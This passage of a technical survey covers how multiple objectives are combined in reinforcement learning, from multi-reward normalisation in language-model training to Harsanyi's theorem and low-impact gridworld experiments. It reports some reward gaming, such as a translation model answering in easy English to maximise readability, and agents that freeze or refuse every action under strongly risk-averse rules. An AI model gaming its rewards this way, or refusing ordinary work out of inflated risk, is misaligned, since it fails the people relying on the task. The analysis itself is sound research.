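When objectives stand for people, the way a designer divides them can determine whose preferences prevail. Suppose a father wants quiet and his three children want music. If each person's preferences form one objective, a plain sum favours music by three to one, other things being equal. If the objectives are "quiet" and "music", the sum gives them equal weight. Under the minimum, the division matters much less, because the father's low score limits the overall score however many children enjoy the music. The same problem arises when objectives stand for moral theories, because a designer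 can list utilitarianism as one theory or as five variants.

Balancing objectives within groups and then between groups still requires someone to choose the groups. The aggregation rule has no information about which concerns deserve separate weight, so whoever writes the list decides, perhaps without noticing.

### How trainers of language models put rewards on one scale

Developers who train language models on several rewards face the same problem, since one reward may be a yes-or-no check and another an open-ended score. Much of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The training program scores every answer, then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer is better than average, and training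 makes those answers more likely. With several rewards, developers usually added them up first and normalised the total in this way.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding rewards before normalising them lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. The paper instead normalises each reward separately and then adds them. Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two, and rescaling a reward has no effect. This gives the rewards equal influence, with each reward's scale set by how much it varies across the model's current answers.

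They tested the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese learned to answer in easy English, which scored 0.99 for readability. On translation into Chinese, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO training, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with separate normalisation. Adding a specific penalty for answers in the wrong language also worked, and cut GRPO's rate to 1.2%. The advantage of normalisation is that it guards against some failures that a designer would not have foreseen and penalised.

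Equal pull can also leave a model almost unchanged when rewards conflict. Separate normalisation had this effect on a Qwen model trained with one reward from a model that tends to prefer long answers and another for matching a reference length. The first reward went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting point as the right behaviour when important rewards conflict. They also concede that equal weights can be wrong when objectives differ in priority, as safety and style do.

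Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reach nearly the same formula by addressing a different problem, which is that adding rewards before normalising them erases distinctions between answers. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, one of which earns neither reward. If the other answer earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, the advantages are the same, so the better answer gets no extra credit. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the answer earns both. *GDPO* then normalises the total across the whole training batch, which keeps it from growing as designers add rewards.

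In five runs on calling software tools, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, and used the correct format in 80.7% and 76.3% of cases respectively. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, but 91.5% of its answers were over the length limit. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

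*GDPO* also shows that giving objectives equal influence can produce very unequal results. With equal weights on correctness and length, models under both methods quickly learned to write short answers, and their correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because brevity was much easier to learn. Liu and colleagues got a better result when they stopped treating the two objectives alike and gave the length reward only for correct answers. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters then scored 57.7% on AIME instead of 53.1%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

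The relative difficulty of rewards can also change during training. In *SAW* (2026), the correctness reward levels off early while the format reward keeps changing, and the proposed method adjusts the reward weights to suit each stage of training.

### The costs of dividing by the standard deviation

Later work confirms that one objective can dominate the others, but also finds problems with normalising each reward separately to prevent this. In an experiment from *Two is better than one* (2026), a model with separately normalised rewards kept its best accuracy through training, while one whose rewards were added first peaked early and then declined. But a small standard deviation may mean that the answers hardly differ. If sixteen answers get politeness scores that differ only in the third decimal place, normalisation stretches those differences until they count as much as the difference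 between right and wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when rewards are divided by their standard deviation as in GRPO, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

Yes-or-no rewards have a related problem. If fifteen of sixteen answers meet the length limit and one does not, the failure gets an advantage of −3.75 and each success gets 0.25, so one answer accounts for half of the total adjustment. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, found this concentration in practice. Their method orders the answers by reward, compresses large gaps with a logarithm and places the answers along a normal curve, which spreads the adjustment more evenly. They used it to train Meituan's LongCat-Flash model.

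A scale computed from the model's current answers also shifts as the model learns. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) therefore measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on a reference set, and keeps them fixed. When Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed values, the model did not exploit the readability reward either, although its results were slightly worse. They concluded that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But fixed values have to be measured in advance and may not suit a different kind of text.

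### When rewards overlap

Normalising each reward separately doesn't stop a concern from counting several times when rewards overlap. The gate from *GDPO* makes this worse, because rewards for format, length and structure that all require a correct answer will rise and fall together. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that such overlap accounted for 34% of the variance of a plain normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

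Both they and Bai, Liu and colleagues whiten the signals before adding them, which means transforming correlated signals into uncorrelated ones of equal variance. Whitening removes only part of the duplication. If a designer lists one concern three times with equal weights, a plain sum counts it three times and the minimum counts it once. With whitening, the sum's count approaches √3, or about 1.7, as the correlation between the copies approaches 1.

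With unequal weights, whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights a and b, Olaleye and colleagues prove that whitening makes the smaller weight negative exactly when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In one of their mathematics runs, accuracy had a weight of 1 and format 0.3, so the threshold was 0.55. The measured correlation was about 0.98, and whitening changed the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The model learned to avoid the requested format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

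On tool calling with three rewards, whitening combined with a change in normalisation gave a 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO, but slightly lower accuracy on new tasks. With two rewards, even the training reward was lower.

There is also reason to doubt the principle, because whitening treats correlation as a sign that two rewards measure the same thing, and rewards for separate concerns can be correlated too. For example, a household robot might do more dusting and more laundry on days when its battery is full. Its owner wants both done, and would not want either to count for less because they tend to happen on the same days.

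## What changes when outcomes are uncertain or build up over time?

A robot can only estimate how much dusting and laundry a plan will get done, because its battery may run low, visitors may arrive or a pipe may leak. To score the plan, it has to average over the possible results. Unless the aggregation rule is a weighted sum, the score can depend on whether the robot averages before or after applying the rule.

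### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

Suppose the rule adds ln(1 + x) for dusting and for laundry, where x is the score on each task. One plan always gives (4, 4), with the dusting score listed first. Another gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability.

| Plan | Average result | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 3.22 | 3.22 |
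| Coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Sure (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 2.40 | 2.40 |

A robot that scores the average result picks the coin, but one that scores each result and then averages the scores picks (4, 4), because both sides of the coin score only 2.40. Researchers call the first method scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). A return is the total reward from one run, and scalarising means turning a list of values into one number. The two methods always agree under a weighted sum. Under a concave rule, the score of the average is at least as high as the average of the scores.

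Whether an agent should score each outcome and then average the scores, or average the outcomes and then score the result, depends on how often it will repeat the plan and who lives with the results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a patient, who goes through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome, so the planner should average the scores. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a company that processes large numbers of videos each day and cares about average power use and speed, so it should score the average. Either method could suit a commuter, who might want to balance cost against comfort over a year of journeys or on every journey. As *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out, two people with the same non-linear utility function can therefore prefer different policies, so a designer who has chosen a transform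 still has to choose whether to average before or after applying it.

Fairness is one argument for scoring the average. Suppose each objective measures how many sweets one of two children gets, and a coin toss decides which child gets them all. The toss gives each child the same chance, but a robot that averages the scores rates it no higher than always giving everything to the first child. A robot that scores the average rates the toss much higher.

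The best policy under SER can also be random. In an example from *AETDICE* with the logarithm as the transform, it picks at random between two actions and scores ln 25. Either of those actions alone scores ln 9, and the best single action, a third one, scores ln 16. Choosing at random may be fine for sweets, but Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen that way.

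### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging the scores leads the robot to pick the sure plan, even though each objective's expected value is 4 under that plan and 5 under the coin. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes this result an argument for the weighted sum. His theorem was about people in a society, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies it to an agent's objectives.

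The first premise is that each objective ranks uncertain prospects by the average of some utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that any ranking does this if it satisfies a few axioms. The most important here is independence: if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when you mix both with the same chance of C. The second premise is that the agent as a whole also satisfies these axioms. The third, Pareto indifference, is that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. From these premises it follows that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, plus a constant:

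V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

By Pareto indifference, the agent's value for a prospect can depend only on the objectives' average utilities, so it can be written as g(v), where v is the list of those averages. A fair coin flip between prospects with averages v and v′ has averages (v + v′)/2. Since the agent ranks prospects by the average of its own utility, its value for the coin flip must be halfway between g(v) and g(v′). The same reasoning holds for any other odds, so g must be a linear function plus a constant. The logarithmic rule fails this requirement because it gives the coin flip's averages a score of 3.58, while its scores for the two prospects average 2.40.

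The two methods of averaging violate different premises. A robot that scores each outcome and then averages the scores violates Pareto indifference, because it prefers a sure (5, 5) to a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), even though the expected value for each objective is 5 either way. A robot that averages the outcomes and then scores the average satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence, because it is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10) yet prefers the toss to either. After the coin lands, this robot prefers to toss again, and it will keep tossing unless it remembers that it has already tossed.

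The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI design. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it were better informed. The post grants that many people dislike adding up utilities because of utility monsters, but argues that any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. A designer who requires non-dominance shares that dislike, so the theorem seems to count against the requirement.

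### Two replies and what they cost

One reply is that the theorem concerns utilities, and the number of dusted shelves need not be a utility. Pitis notes that if a non-linear transform enters the sum, the values it is applied to are not utilities in the theorem's sense. Suppose that the utility of x shelves is ln(1 + x), and likewise for laundry. The expected utility for each objective is then 1.20 from the coin and 1.61 from the sure plan, so (4, 4) is better for both and the conflict disappears. Harsanyi's weighted sum becomes a sum of transformed values, and the transforms can make an objective's influence fade or cap it. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a related doubt, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection": the utility numbers may have no connection to anyone's well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that the economist Amartya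 Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics.

A drawback of this reply is that the same curve determines both how an objective's gains compare with those of other objectives and how much risk the robot takes within that objective. If dusting were its only task, the robot would choose to dust 2.4 shelves for certain over an even chance of dusting 10 or none. That caution doesn't benefit an owner who cares only about the number of shelves dusted in a year. The reply also rules out some ways of softening the minimum, such as the log-sum-exp form and the harmonic mean. These are not sums of separate functions, so a robot that averages those scores violates the theorem's premises whatever utility each objective has.

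The other reply is to reject the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects. The coin flip never produces (5, 5). The owner comes home either to no dusting or to no laundry, and would have preferred (4, 4) in both cases. The coin flip has the higher expected score on each objective only when that objective is considered without the other. If the objectives stood for people, one could argue that each person is entitled to take the gamble, but that argument doesn't apply to scores for laundry and dusting.

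This reply means the robot gets less done for the owner. Over 1,000 afternoons, the sure plan brings each objective 4,000 points, while the coin would almost certainly have brought each about 5,000. The designer can recover the difference by applying the logarithm to the total over many afternoons. If the robot has to make the same choice every time, the sure plan then scores higher over periods of up to four afternoons, and the coin scores higher over five or more. So a designer who rejects the condition has to specify the period over which the owner wants balance.

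The theorem also assumes that all the preferences use the same probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails when they don't. This assumption is usually harmless for objectives inside one robot, since the robot has one set of forecasts. If the objectives represent people who disagree about the facts, the argument for the weighted sum is weaker.

The first reply seems to require less change than the second for rules such as ELA (the capped exponential rule), which already add up transformed values. It makes the theorem compatible with non-dominance, but the theorem then does not help choose the curve.

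### Gambles with unlimited prizes

Risk, however, limits which curves are suitable. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithm to give the St Petersburg game a finite value. In one version, the game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. The average of ln(1 + x) is only about 1.66, so the game is worth about as much to the robot as 4.3 guaranteed chores.

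In 1934 another mathematician, Karl Menger, pointed out that larger prizes can make the average logarithmic score infinite too. For example, the prize with probability 2⁻ᵏ could be exp(2ᵏ) − 1 chores. Its logarithmic score is 2ᵏ, so each prize again adds 1 to the average. The first three prizes are about 6, 54 and 2,980 chores, and the fourth is nearly 9 million.

The same construction works against any transform without a ceiling, however slowly it rises, because some prize is always large enough to score 2ᵏ. If a transform has a ceiling M, its average can't exceed M. So fading influence is not enough under risk, and only a ceiling blocks every such gamble.

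SFELLA scores gains by their logarithm, so anyone can exploit it by promising a large enough prize, even one that nobody could supply. Three units of certain damage lower the robot's score by about 19 points. A stranger offers 10 to the power of 10 million chores in return for the damage, and the robot gives the offer a one-in-a-million chance of being honest. The logarithm of the prize is about 23 million, so the offer adds about 23 points in expectation and the robot accepts. Philosophers call this kind of trick Pascal's mugging. Under ELA the same promise adds at most a millionth of a point.

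### Small chances of disaster

ELA caps how much a gain can add to the score but not how much a shortfall can subtract, so a tiny chance of a large shortfall can decide what the robot does. Suppose an action carries a one-in-a-million chance of a shortfall of 15 on one objective. Under ELA that shortfall subtracts e¹⁵ − 1, or about 3.27 million points, so the risk lowers the expected score by about 3.27 points. A second objective that starts at zero can add less than 1 point, however large its gain, so the robot will refuse the action. Under a plain sum, a gain of 0.000015 on the second objective would be enough to offset the risk.

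If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the robot refuses to act once the shortfall reaches 13.8 units. Making the disaster ten times rarer raises that threshold by only 2.3 units. A vacuum cleaner can start a fire, so ordinary housework might carry such risks, in which case the robot does nothing.

Fairly ordinary risks can make the average penalty infinite. Suppose damage follows an exponential distribution, a standard model in which larger amounts become steadily rarer. If the average damage is half a unit, ELA's average penalty is 1 point, but if the average damage is one unit, the average penalty is infinite. A penalty of x + x² for a shortfall of x is much milder, and would give the one-in-a-million shortfall of 15 an average penalty of 0.00024 points. But under any increasing concave transform, some risks still have an infinite average penalty, because the transform's losses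 have no lower limit and Menger's construction works on losses as well as on prizes.

The robot also has to learn these probabilities from experience. After 100,000 practice afternoons, there is a 90% probability that it has never seen the one-in-a-million event, in which case its estimate leaves out the 3.27 points. If it has seen the event once, its estimate is 33 points, ten times too high.

If the robot instead scores the average outcome, the disaster barely affects the score. The average shortfall is 0.000015, and ELA's penalty for it is about the same, some 200,000 times smaller than before. So the same formula can make a robot refuse nearly everything or ignore the risk of a house fire, depending on whether it averages before or after scoring. Where one bad result is irreversible, averaging the scores seems the better choice, combined with a loss curve much gentler than an exponential.

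### Each step, the whole run or the learned estimate

When rewards build up over time, the designer can apply the transform to the reward at each step before adding the results, to each run's total, or to the robot's learned estimate of the total. The table gives ELA's penalty for three patterns of damage, without discounting.

| Damage during a run | Transform each step | Transform each run's total | Transform the estimated average |
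|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scratches of 0.5 | 6.5 | 147 | 147 |
| One crash of 5 | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| A 1% chance of a crash of 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Applying the transform at each step suits harm that depends on a single moment. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car, where a hard impact is far more dangerous than a light one and many light impacts do not add up to a hard one. For gains, the method defeats much of the transform's purpose, because each chore starts again from zero and the hundredth adds as much as the first.

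Transforming the total suits harm that accumulates. Transforming the estimate, as Smith and colleagues do, lets the agent learn each objective's estimate in the usual way, but the output of a loss-averse rule then depends on the expected loss and hardly at all on how uncertain that loss is.

Mertens and colleagues compared the three methods on an invented work schedule. Three employees with different levels of skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and a program assigns the tasks every day for 30 days. Exposure counts as harmful above roughly 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. The program that transformed each day's dose kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill. Ignoring random variation, this gives the most skilled employee a safe 17.5 units a day but a harmful 525 over the month. The program that transformed each month's total rotated the tasks and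 kept each employee's monthly exposure near 400 units, though daily exposure sometimes exceeded the limit. The program that transformed the average monthly total protected the two more skilled employees but not the third.

They then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores together, borrowing the "and" of fuzzy logic. The resulting program sacrificed the third employee even more, probably in part because each score still added up the employees, so two safe people could make up for one in danger. The researchers also used an S-shaped curve, so further exposure barely lowered the score of somebody already far over the limit. They present the example as an illustration, with three training runs for each method, but it shows that a conjunction across timescales doesn't protect individual employees if their scores are still added together.

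### Why the agent has to remember

Suppose the robot transforms each run's total and can choose among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in the morning and again in the afternoon. If it starts from zero and chooses only once, (4, 4) is best. If it chose (10, 0) in the morning, the best afternoon choice is (0, 10), which scores 4.80 against 4.32 for (4, 4). The best choice therefore depends on the robot's totals so far as well as on the available options.

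Standard algorithms do not account for this dependence because they rely on the Bellman equation, which treats the value of a state as the reward now plus the value of what follows. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a non-linear utility function does not distribute over this sum. Designers also often add small "shaping" rewards to guide learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under a non-linear rule, these may distort the score unless the agent treats them as a separate objective.

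Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives' expected returns. Such a reward therefore cannot express maximin, strict priority or thresholds, apart from trivial cases such as maximin when one objective is always the lowest. They also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one reward's return from a run equals the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. No ordinary reward can therefore have the logarithm of another reward's return as its own return.

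The forum commenter who thought that maximising S(V) was just single-objective reinforcement learning was therefore right that S(V) is a single score, but wrong to treat it as an ordinary reward. The proofs set a demanding standard, because they require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If a designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, there is always an ordinary reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They acknowledge that an ordinary reward may be able to express a transform in a particular environment where many runs are impossible, but the designer would need detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward might not work in another.

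Memory gets around the limit by changing what counts as a state. *AETDICE* adds the running totals and the time to the state, and pays the agent for the change in the transformed total:

reward = F(total so far + new reward) − F(total so far).

With F(x) = ln(1 + x), the reward is 0.69 for the first chore and 0.095 for the tenth. The rewards for ten chores add up to exactly F(10) = ln 11, and an ordinary algorithm can learn from them. But including the running totals in the state makes the learning problem much larger. If the robot tracks three objectives and each running total can take 100 values, each original state becomes a million states.

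### Objectives with different discount rates

Even an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives can need memory. Pitis imagines an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares mostly about playing now. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding the two discounted totals.

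| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts work off again. It ends up always playing, the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, and its preferences today about tomorrow's action match its preferences tomorrow. Then no fixed combination works for arbitrary objectives with different discount factors. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination must be a weighted sum, and a weighted sum keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time only if the agent and every objective share the same discount factor.

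He fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective.

The remedy fits poorly with non-dominance because the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step. After 20 steps it is about 127,000 times its starting value, and the most patient objective eventually determines almost everything. Pitis worries about a related result, that the agent's initial preferences control the whole future, and proposes "historical discounting", which pulls the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With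 a moderate pull, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the initial preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the plan that following those preferences forever would have produced. That seems a small loss for preserving the influence of the other objective.

### Algorithms for concave rules

When the robot scores the average result, even running totals are not enough, because the value of an extra hour of dusting depends on how much dusting the policy does on average, which can't be determined from a single run. *AETDICE* instead searches over how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Its formula, G(average of F(return)), covers both methods. If F leaves the return unchanged, the agent scores the average, and if G is a plain sum, it averages the scores. F and G can also both be nonlinear. The algorithm learns from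 a fixed set of recorded runs, so the agent does not have to experiment in the house, and it penalises policies that stray far from those runs.

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of rewards over time with other measures, so an agent can maximise the lowest reward in a run, the mean, or a soft maximum. They do this with versions of the Bellman equation that carry forward one or two running statistics. An owner could use the method to judge the robot by its worst hour. It handles only a single reward, so it can balance rewards across time, but balancing several objectives requires another rule. Tang and colleagues also describe an early method that was meant to maximise the expected peak reward but mistakenly swapped the average and the maximum, so it maximised the peak of the average rewards.

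*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) bounds how many runs an agent needs to learn a policy within ε of the best, when the objective is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. For one of the paper's algorithms, the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴. Another algorithm reuses old runs and needs only about 1/ε², but its guarantee includes an additional error that depends on the class of policies. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many runs with the first algorithm and 4 times as many with the second. The second rate matches that of ordinary reinforcement learning under comparable assumptions.

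These guarantees do not carry over directly to a rule that balances objectives. Lin and colleagues assume that the value of visiting one state more often depends only on how often the agent already visits that state, or at most on its visits to a limited number of other states. If laundry is scored by the logarithm of the total number of shirts folded, the value of folding a shirt in the bedroom depends on the shirts folded in every other room. Lin and colleagues also apply a separate concave function at each time step and add the results, so folding many shirts in the morning does not lower the value of folding more in the afternoon.

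## How have such rules performed in simulated tasks?

Most balancing rules have no such guarantee, so the evidence on how they behave comes from simulated agents. Researchers have mostly used gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The rewards are simple enough that researchers can often work out from the formulas what an agent should do and compare that with what it did.

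### Food and drink

Matthias Rolf introduced one of the simplest of these worlds in 2020, together with the capped rule MORE. On the food tile, the agent gains 0.1 food per step and loses 0.09 drink. On the drink tile, it gains 0.02 drink and loses 0.018 food. On a tile between them, it loses 0.001 of each. The task never ends. To keep both needs from getting worse, the agent has to drink for about five steps for each step it eats.

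Under a weighted sum with equal weights, a step on the food tile is worth 0.01 and a step on the drink tile 0.002. The sum is therefore highest if the agent stays on the food tile forever. After 1,000 steps there it would have gained 100 units of food and lost 90 of drink.

When Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment, their weighted-sum agent did settle on one resource. Agents using MORE or SFELLA (the rule with a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses) alternated between eating and drinking. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, both types spent about 11% of their time eating and 56% to 57% drinking, a drinking-to-eating ratio of roughly 5.3. Neither need got worse on average.

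SFELLA gained slightly more food than MORE over those 5,000 steps, 0.98 units compared with 0.55, a gap of about four steps' worth of eating. Smith and colleagues suggest that MORE pushes the agent to stay balanced at every moment, so the agent crosses the empty tile more often and loses time, much as people do when they switch between tasks. The difference in crossing time was not significant in this world, but it was in a version with a third resource, where the agent spent 29.5% of its steps on the empty tile under MORE and 27.6% under SFELLA.

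The methods section of their paper gives rewards of 0.1 for food and 0.02 for drink, as above, but the discussion of the balance between the two swaps these figures. Given the time MORE spent on each tile, the methods' figures imply gains of about 0.14 units of food and 1.4 of drink per 1,000 steps, close to the reported 0.11 and 1.4. With the swapped figures, the agent would have lost about 8 units of food and gained 46 of drink. So the error is in the text, not the simulation, but it weakens the paper's explanation, which relies on the food tile giving much less food than the agent loses in drink there.

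### Four tasks with side effects

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew and co-authors studied how to balance a task against leaving the surroundings undisturbed, rather than how to balance two things the agent should pursue, such as eating and drinking. Their alignment reward depends on the change in disturbance, so an agent that undoes some damage earns back the lost reward. Of the several non-linear rules they compared, a thresholded ordering that puts alignment first became the standard for later work.

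Smith and colleagues tested their rules against this thresholded agent in four tasks from that work. In each task, an agent earns 50 points for finishing and loses one point per step.

In Breakable Bottles, the agent has to bring two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three tiles in between, and a dropped bottle breaks. In Unbreakable Bottles, it can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Doors, the short route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box, and a careless push leaves the box stuck in a corner.

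A separate performance score, which is hidden from the agents, is the task reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor, 10 for an open door or 25 for each wall the box ends up touching. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 more without learning, and the researchers repeated this process 100 times. The table gives the average performance scores.

| Task | SFELLA, learning | Thresholded, learning | Weighted sum, learning | SFELLA, trained | Thresholded, trained | Weighted sum, trained |
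|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 36 | 36 | 27.4 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 | 43 | 43 | 25 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 | 4.4 | 40 | −4 |

In Breakable Bottles, an agent that carries one bottle on each of two trips always scores 36. Carrying both at once saves about eight steps and scores about 44 if neither falls, but there is a 27% chance that one will, so the average score is about 28. The weighted-sum agent scored 27.4 after training, so it had probably learned to take the risk.

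SFELLA beat the thresholded agent during learning in three tasks and matched it afterwards in all three. Its lead was substantial only in Breakable Bottles, where it was 4.7 points per episode, equivalent to about one broken bottle every eleven episodes. In the other two tasks, the lead was less than a point. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Smith and colleagues claimed faster learning only for Breakable Bottles, which seems the safer summary.

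The thresholded agent did worse there because it sometimes stalled. While exploring, it would pick up both bottles. It could not put one down, and every step towards the goal risked a breakage that its threshold ruled out, so it stood still. Standing still lowered its score on the task objective, which counts for nothing until alignment is satisfied. In some runs its task score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000, once the agent explored less and stopped getting stuck this way. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so a long enough delay outweighs a small risk.

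Smith and colleagues concede that the thresholded agent's behaviour is probably the best policy if a minimum level of safety is required and the task is optional. An agent that freezes while holding two bottles doesn't break anything. Their case for SFELLA is strongest when an agent has to learn in the real world, where each mistake during training does actual damage.

### The capped rule and the squared penalty

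ELA, which makes the same choices as MORE, did poorly in this first experiment except in Breakable Bottles. It averaged −9.3 in Doors and 16.4 in Unbreakable Bottles during learning, far behind the weighted sum in both. A likely reason is the size of the rewards. At ordinary computer precision, ELA's score for any value above about 37 is rounded to exactly 1, its ceiling. Routes worth 43 and 45 points therefore get the same score, and the agent has no incentive to hurry. In Sokoban, where hurrying causes the damage, ELA averaged 5.3 and SFELLA averaged −10.3.

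SEBA, the rule with squared penalties, had averages within 0.06 of the weighted sum's in all four tasks. This fits the formulas, since a violation of one unit subtracts one point under either rule. When the researchers multiplied the alignment reward by ten, a violation subtracted 100 points under SEBA and 10 under the weighted sum. SEBA's average in Sokoban then rose to 10.9, while the weighted sum's stayed at −15.

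The tasks were also unsuited to SEBA because it requires alignment values that never rise above zero, whereas an agent gets a positive alignment reward for picking up a dropped bottle. Squaring that reward would turn it into a penalty for cleaning up. Smith and colleagues noticed the mismatch only after the results came in.

### Rewards a hundred times larger or smaller

To test whether one objective would dominate, the researchers multiplied either the task reward or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. In the Doors task, the formulas explain all the results after training. An agent that leaves the doors open saves two steps, so it earns 45 points instead of 43, but it loses one unit of alignment reward. The weighted-sum agent leaves them open because it gains 2 and loses 1. When the task reward is multiplied by 0.1, leaving them open gains only 0.2 and still loses 1, so the agent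 closes them.

Under SFELLA, the two extra points add ln 46 − ln 44, or 0.044, to the score, and an open door subtracts 1.72. Making the task reward a hundred times larger raises the gain only to ln 4,501 − ln 4,301, or about 0.045, because the larger scale adds roughly the same constant to both plans' scores. The SFELLA agent closed the doors at every scale of the task reward. It left them open only when the alignment reward was scaled down to a hundredth, which reduced the penalty for an open door to 0.01.

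This is good evidence that fading influence can be enough when an agent chooses between two ways of doing the same task. The results were similar in Breakable Bottles, where SFELLA scored 36 after training at every scale of the task reward, while the weighted sum's score fell from 36 at the smallest scale to 16 at the largest.

In Sokoban, the results were reversed. As the task reward increased from 0.01 to 100 times its original size, SFELLA's scores after training were 40, 32.5, 4.4, 3.0 and 3.0. The quick push scores −4 and the slow push 40, so an average of 4.4 would result if about one agent in five had learned the slow push. The thresholded agent scored 40 at every scale. It uses the task reward only to choose between plans that are equal on alignment, so multiplying that reward can't change its ranking of plans. Smith and colleagues guess that getting alignment right before pursuing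 the task is especially important in Sokoban.

Their abstract states that SFELLA showed "relative robustness improvements against changes in objective scale". Their discussion of the same experiment calls the finding contrary to the hypothesis that SFELLA would be most useful when scales change. Counting the significant differences from the thresholded agent during learning gives this comparison:

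| Setting | Comparisons | SFELLA better | SFELLA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Task reward rescaled | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Alignment reward rescaled | 16 | 6 | 2 |

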